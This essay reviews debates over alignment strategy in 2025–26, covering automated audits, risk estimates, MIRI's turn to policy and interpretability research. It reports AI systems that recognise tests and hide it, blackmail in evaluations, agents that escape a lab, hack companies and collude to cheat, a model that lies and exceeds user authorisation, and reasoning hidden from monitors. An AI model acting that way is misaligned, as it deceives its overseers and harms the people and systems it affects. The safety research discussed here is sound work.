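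Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment at the time was an automated audit, in which one AI agent tries to make a model misbehave in a difficult situation and another model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike's main lesson was that simple changes to training were very effective.

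Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make such results misleading. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned. Leike concluded that this awareness explained only a small part of the progress. Another of his examples, that blackmail nearly disappeared in Sonnet 4.5, is weaker evidence because Anthropic had trained that model on situations like the tests.

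Leike also thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They would still be able to read and understand the model's work. If that is right, early arrival may be much less hopeless than the 1% in the example. But Leike reports little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, despite considerable effort. A reader also pointed out that copies of one model tend to share biases, so they would not catch one another's mistakes the way independent human researchers do.

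Some researchers have changed their plans or estimates. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. One reason for such optimism is that language models, unlike the game-playing systems of the 2010s, learn a good deal about human values from their training text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that models pick up humanlike motivations in this way, but has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

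Evan Hubinger reads much of the same evidence differently. In early 2024 Hubinger gave probabilities that three causes of misalignment would prove catastrophic, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* goes back over them:

| Cause of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, as of 2024 | Evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Looks unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a bad character | 10–15% | Has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
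| Long tasks in the real world reward seeking power | 20–25% | Developers had done little such training |

The good news mainly concerns the cause that Hubinger had thought least dangerous. The misbehaving models of 2025 often revealed bad intentions in their written reasoning, so researchers could see what was wrong and correct it. A more capable model might hide its intentions. Hubinger worried most about the third cause, because a task such as running a business over a long period rewards a model for gathering money and influence and for avoiding shutdown.

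Events in 2026 gave the pessimists more evidence to cite. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This resembles the behaviour Hubinger feared from long tasks. But the incidents did not end in catastrophe, and someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso that people can fail many times and learn from it could count them as failures people can learn from.

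In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what users had authorised and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). An optimist can say that the tests worked and the company acted on them, but a pessimist can answer that a leading company's newer model was less honest than the one before it, and that the tests would not have caught a model that hid its behaviour well enough.

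In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that safe, aligned AI was possible but would not happen without regulation. After the cancellation, he said that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

People who agree about how current models behave can still disagree about the danger. Subramani (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, was about 90% sure that current AIs do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that is true now, Subramani thought there was an 80% chance it would stay true up to early superintelligence. Subramani still thought the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment could exceed 10%, because of rare inputs on which a model behaves badly. Cotton-Barratt was not persuaded by that last step,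 and tentatively expected most of the risk to come from AIs that consistently have large-scale goals nobody intended.

Good behaviour by models that people can still supervise is only modest evidence about superhuman ones, since many pessimists expected the serious trouble to come later. But modest evidence can matter when early work becomes the better choice at only 16% doubt that alignment is very hard. Suppose someone was 90% sure at the start of 2025 that alignment was very hard, and thought that year's progress was twice as likely if alignment was only moderately hard. Their doubt should have risen from 10% to 18%, which is past the threshold. If they then judged the incidents of 2026 to be twice as likely if alignment was very hard, their doubt should have fallen back to 10%, making late work the better choice again. A conclusion that changes this easily is too unstable to plan a career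 around, let alone a field.

### Delaying AI instead

A pessimist who thinks that success depends on AI arriving late could support trying to slow it down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) treats the ability to restrain AI development as one of three factors in making it safe, along with progress on safety itself and the ability to judge how large the risks are.

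The example shows roughly how much delay is worth. If alignment is very hard, moving one percentage point of probability from early to late arrival raises the overall chance of success by 0.29 points. To match that, late work would have to raise the chance of success in the late case from 30% to about 31.5%. If alignment is moderately hard, the same delay adds 0.5 points, and early work could match it by raising the chance of success in the early case from 40% to about 40.6%. Delay therefore adds more to the overall chance of success if alignment is moderately hard. But matching it through research is harder if alignment is very hard, because going from 30% to 31.5% takes more than twice as much work as going from 40% to 40.6%.

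This assumes that a deliberate delay is as useful as a natural one, which depends on who slows down and what they do with the time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of MIRI, which had by then turned to policy. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive response by governments can prevent it. So even extreme pessimists about alignment need not conclude that early arrival is hopeless or that theory is the best use of their time.

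In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) also thinks that a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but objects to demands that safety-minded companies stop on their own, without a plan for what happens if their rivals carry on. As a backup, Alexander proposes that the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together near the end, for as long as their lead over the others lasts, and spend those months on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI.

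In their debate *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) disagreed at first about whether to put effort into alignment or into slowing AI, but ended up much closer together. The two kinds of work support each other in places. A pause lasting decades would give foundational researchers the time that a 25-year programme needs. A pause of two to six months would be too short, and the researchers' most useful contribution to it would probably be a clear list of problems for the AI systems to work on.

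## What organisations did when their beliefs changed

MIRI spent most of two decades on technical alignment research, then turned to persuading governments to halt the development of advanced AI. It published its reasons throughout, so it is a useful case for judging how much a change in expected AI timelines alters a research programme.

### Theory first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky found this assumption completely wrong when he first looked into the problem, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk. In 2013 it made foundational theory its priority, while also trying to help the young alignment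 field outside MIRI start well.

MIRI worked on theory mainly because it thought theory had to come before developers chose a design. That reasoning required enough time to finish the theory, but it didn't depend on a particular date for AGI, and MIRI's researchers never agreed on one. In 2017, their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035, and a year or two earlier they had thought this even more likely. MIRI's theorists in 2013 may well have expected to have twenty years or more.

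MIRI had not always thought alignment would take so long. One reader of the strategy update, who had argued with MIRI in 2011, recalled that MIRI seemed overconfident at the time that it could solve both AI capabilities and alignment quickly.

### A nearer date in 2017

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff wrote that they now thought AGI was more likely to come soon. Money and talent were flowing into the field, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI. The Go program AlphaGo had also gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best in a few months, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI took this to mean that AI might also need fewer breakthroughs to match people in other areas. On average, its researchers gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035.

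A modest increase in the odds MIRI gave to early AGI had several effects. MIRI expected fewer important new organisations to appear before AGI, so it spent more effort on its relationships with existing ones. It said that shorter timelines changed which lines of research could produce results in time and made AGI more likely to resemble the machine-learning systems of the day. It also stopped publishing much of its new research, partly to avoid speeding up AI and leaving less time for alignment.

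MIRI also had other reasons to reconsider its research. Nate Soares rated its progress each year from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress:

| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about logical facts and the physical world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a more intelligent successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors in a system's design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
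| Specifying what a system should value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The theorists had done best on the first problem, which includes logical induction, and worst on the last two, which are closer to what a developer would need. The suspend button belongs to the fourth problem, for which Soares had predicted a 3 in both 2015 and 2016.

MIRI kept its theoretical work as a major focus but added research that relied much more on programming and experiments. MIRI (2018) explained that it was easier to hire for this research. New theorists had needed almost exactly the right research taste, but people working on the new projects had more guidance about what to try next, so more mathematicians and engineers could contribute. MIRI could also afford more staff. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42% coming in cryptocurrency during a boom.

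During 2017, MIRI cut back a separate agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, which it had begun in 2016. This work seemed more valuable given the nearer date, if AGI was now likelier to resemble such systems. But the problems had proved harder to make progress on than MIRI's other work, and the researchers working on them had left for other projects. MIRI still considered the problems highly important, but it lacked a promising approach to them.

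### Failed research and a political opening

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had kept much of the work private, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the ideas were bad or had just needed more time. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. Its team of theorists stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

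By the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers thought AGI was close. In a poll, their median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, but one answer of 52 years raised it considerably. MIRI said its timelines were already short before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that these models made some of its staff more pessimistic because dangerous AGI now seemed possible with few or no further advances in algorithms.

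Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a halt was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians had also become interested. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. At the beginning of the year, MIRI had not expected that much interest.

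MIRI then prioritised policy and communications over alignment research. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Its main project the following year was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its governance researchers drafted an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence.

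By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and planned to hire more (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million for research, which also had to cover most of its governance work. It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". MIRI did not know whether donors who had funded alignment theory would also fund politics. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, the fundraiser raised $3.4 million, or 56% of its goal, but large donations afterwards helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves. In 2026 MIRI started an AI news channel and compiled statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures in favour of international coordination.

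### Which belief made the difference

MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in communication, which had gone fairly well. Hope of a solution in time depends on beliefs about both when AI will arrive and how long the research will take. Suppose a group expects AI in 20 years and a solution in 15. The solution will be five years late if AI comes ten years sooner than expected, or if the research takes ten years longer.

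MIRI received both kinds of bad news, but at different times:

| Year | What MIRI did | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Added research based on programming | AGI before 2035 seemed likelier, and the new work looked promising |
| 2020 | Stopped relying on that research | Its leaders had lost hope in it |
| 2023 | Put policy and communications first | No solution seemed likely in time, and the public and politicians were receptive |

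MIRI began to scale back its alignment research about two years before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before the political opening of 2023. Disappointing research results are therefore the best explanation for the cutback, while the political opening explains much of what MIRI chose to do instead. Expecting advanced AI sooner had its clearest effect in 2017, when it changed MIRI's research without ending it. It probably mattered in 2020 too, since it is easier to persist with slow research when there seems to be plenty of time.

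Expecting advanced AI sooner could not by itself justify policy work, because international agreements also take years. MIRI thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan that it knew of. That judgment required comparing the prospects of research with those of politics, and both had changed.

MIRI might not return to theory even if AI turned out to be forty years away. It holds that alignment research probably won't succeed in time unless governments slow AI down, which suggests that more time would make the research more valuable. But Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On that view, giving today's theorists another few decades would not be enough. MIRI originally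 started theoretical work early because it believed alignment was very hard, but a stronger version of that belief is a reason for today's theorists to stop.

### People who still wanted research

Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update, agreeing that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term but arguing that its strength over a longer period was research. Thiergart thought MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and direct its technical work towards problems that regulators face, such as writing safety standards based on measurements, where its experience with theory could also help. Thiergart also expected influencing decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more over the following one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. The dissent was therefore about MIRI's choice of audience as well as its neglect of research,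 and it didn't depend on AI being far off.

Some readers defended foundational work itself. One thought people might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. This reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists had similarly spent decades searching for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, because they assumed that absolute rest existed. The problem looked hopeless until Einstein dropped that assumption. The reader concluded that the field should support more people with their own unusual ideas.

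One failed research programme is weak evidence that theory cannot succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the right theory is within reach, and that if it is, any one programme has a 20% chance of finding it. A single failure should lower the 50% only to about 44%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 10%, but failures by ten researchers who share the same mistaken assumption would be much weaker evidence. MIRI's experience is therefore stronger evidence about MIRI's approach than about whether theory can succeed.

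The reader also cited Newton and Darwin as people whose ideas arrived suddenly, but these historical examples are less convincing evidence of speed. Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years before publishing *On the Origin of Species*, which shows that a theory can surprise everyone else even if its author spent decades on it.

Other readers worried about MIRI's influence. One complained that MIRI had given up and so demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another also found the decision demoralising, but replied that an organisation should do what it believes will work, not pretend to have hope to encourage others. A third feared that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment seemed to improve over the next few years, whether or not the improvement was real. This concern was reasonable, since models did become better behaved in 2025, as Leike reported.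 The reader who remembered the debates of 2011 thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is.

### Interpretability teams turn to nearer problems

Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from long-term research, in its case towards shorter-term research. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Over the past year it had shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

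Lindsey's reasons mostly concern existing problems. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needed to find out why. People can often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but developers have more need to look inside a model when it leaves more of its thinking out of the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

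The team's results had also changed its view of what was practical. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language was working better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a way to do this with two copies of a language model. The first copy receives the numbers that represent the internal state of the model under study and writes a description of them. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

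The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, but they became more informative as it went on. Anthropic used the descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

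The reasons Lindsey gives for the shift do not show how much of it depended on beliefs about timing. A horizon of 6 to 18 months fits a belief that transformative AI is very close, but a team with real misbehaviour to investigate and a new tool that helps would have good reasons to make the same change even if it expected transformative AI in 2050.

A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier and separated the two causes more clearly. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a substantial probability to AGI within two to five years, so the team values work that pays off in that time. But the team says it would want research with frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because such research makes faster progress for the same effort. The team thinks either reason alone is enough to justify much of the approach.

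The team had learned the value of feedback from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating concepts that share a network's neurons. The researchers kept improving their technical scores but could not say what the improvements meant for AI safety. When they tried the method on practical tasks, the results were often poor. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a report of these negative results among the company's work.

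Google DeepMind contrasts this with a simpler success at Anthropic. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave, but it had learned to recognise when it was being tested. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. For the DeepMind team, at least, disappointing progress and the need for feedback explain most of the change, and short timelines make it more urgent.

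### A dispute about what is tractable

In October 2026, two months before Lindsey's update, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that fully explaining neural networks has become easier. If so, part of the case for these changes is out of date. Cammarata's paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to the neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It argues that researchers misread the neuron, which was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If that is right, researchers can study a network directly, without untangling its concepts first.

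Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the same image model had made sense. Cammarata blames this mainly on ordinary flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. With a better design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. According to the essay, researchers can now also understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

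Other researchers doubt that this makes the larger problem easier. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory nonprofit, said that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. The two sides may be measuring different things, since recognising what each neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how they together produce a decision. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. It is a reason to keep some people on the ambitious version of the research, but Anthropic would need monitors for its present models even if the hypothesis were correct.

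### Who still does foundational work

The people who kept working on foundations in 2025 and 2026 did not necessarily expect AI to arrive late. MIRI's remaining alignment research is the clearest example. In 2023, its researchers' median forecast implied AGI around 2032, and the organisation doubts that the research will succeed by then. The work makes most sense as preparation for a world in which governments agree to a halt, giving theorists more time. MIRI once assumed that theorists would have plenty of time, but it now spends most of its effort trying to get them more.

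John Wentworth still wanted to put basic theory first in 2025. He had argued that it hardly matters whether AI is 10 or 30 years away. Other theorists hope that AI systems will finish the research that humans start. Neither argument requires confidence that AI is far off, although both become weaker if it is only a year away.

A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended long-term research on different grounds, suggesting that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, in the reader's view, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. This is a fair objection to demanding a practical purpose from every project. But it gives a funder no way to recognise the next Darwin among many people with unproven theories, and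 the DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows that able researchers can work for a long time without finding out whether they are making progress. The team's compromise is to allow exploration for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would test the result. That could suit someone studying a trained network, but a theorist working on the suspend button might need years before having anything to test.
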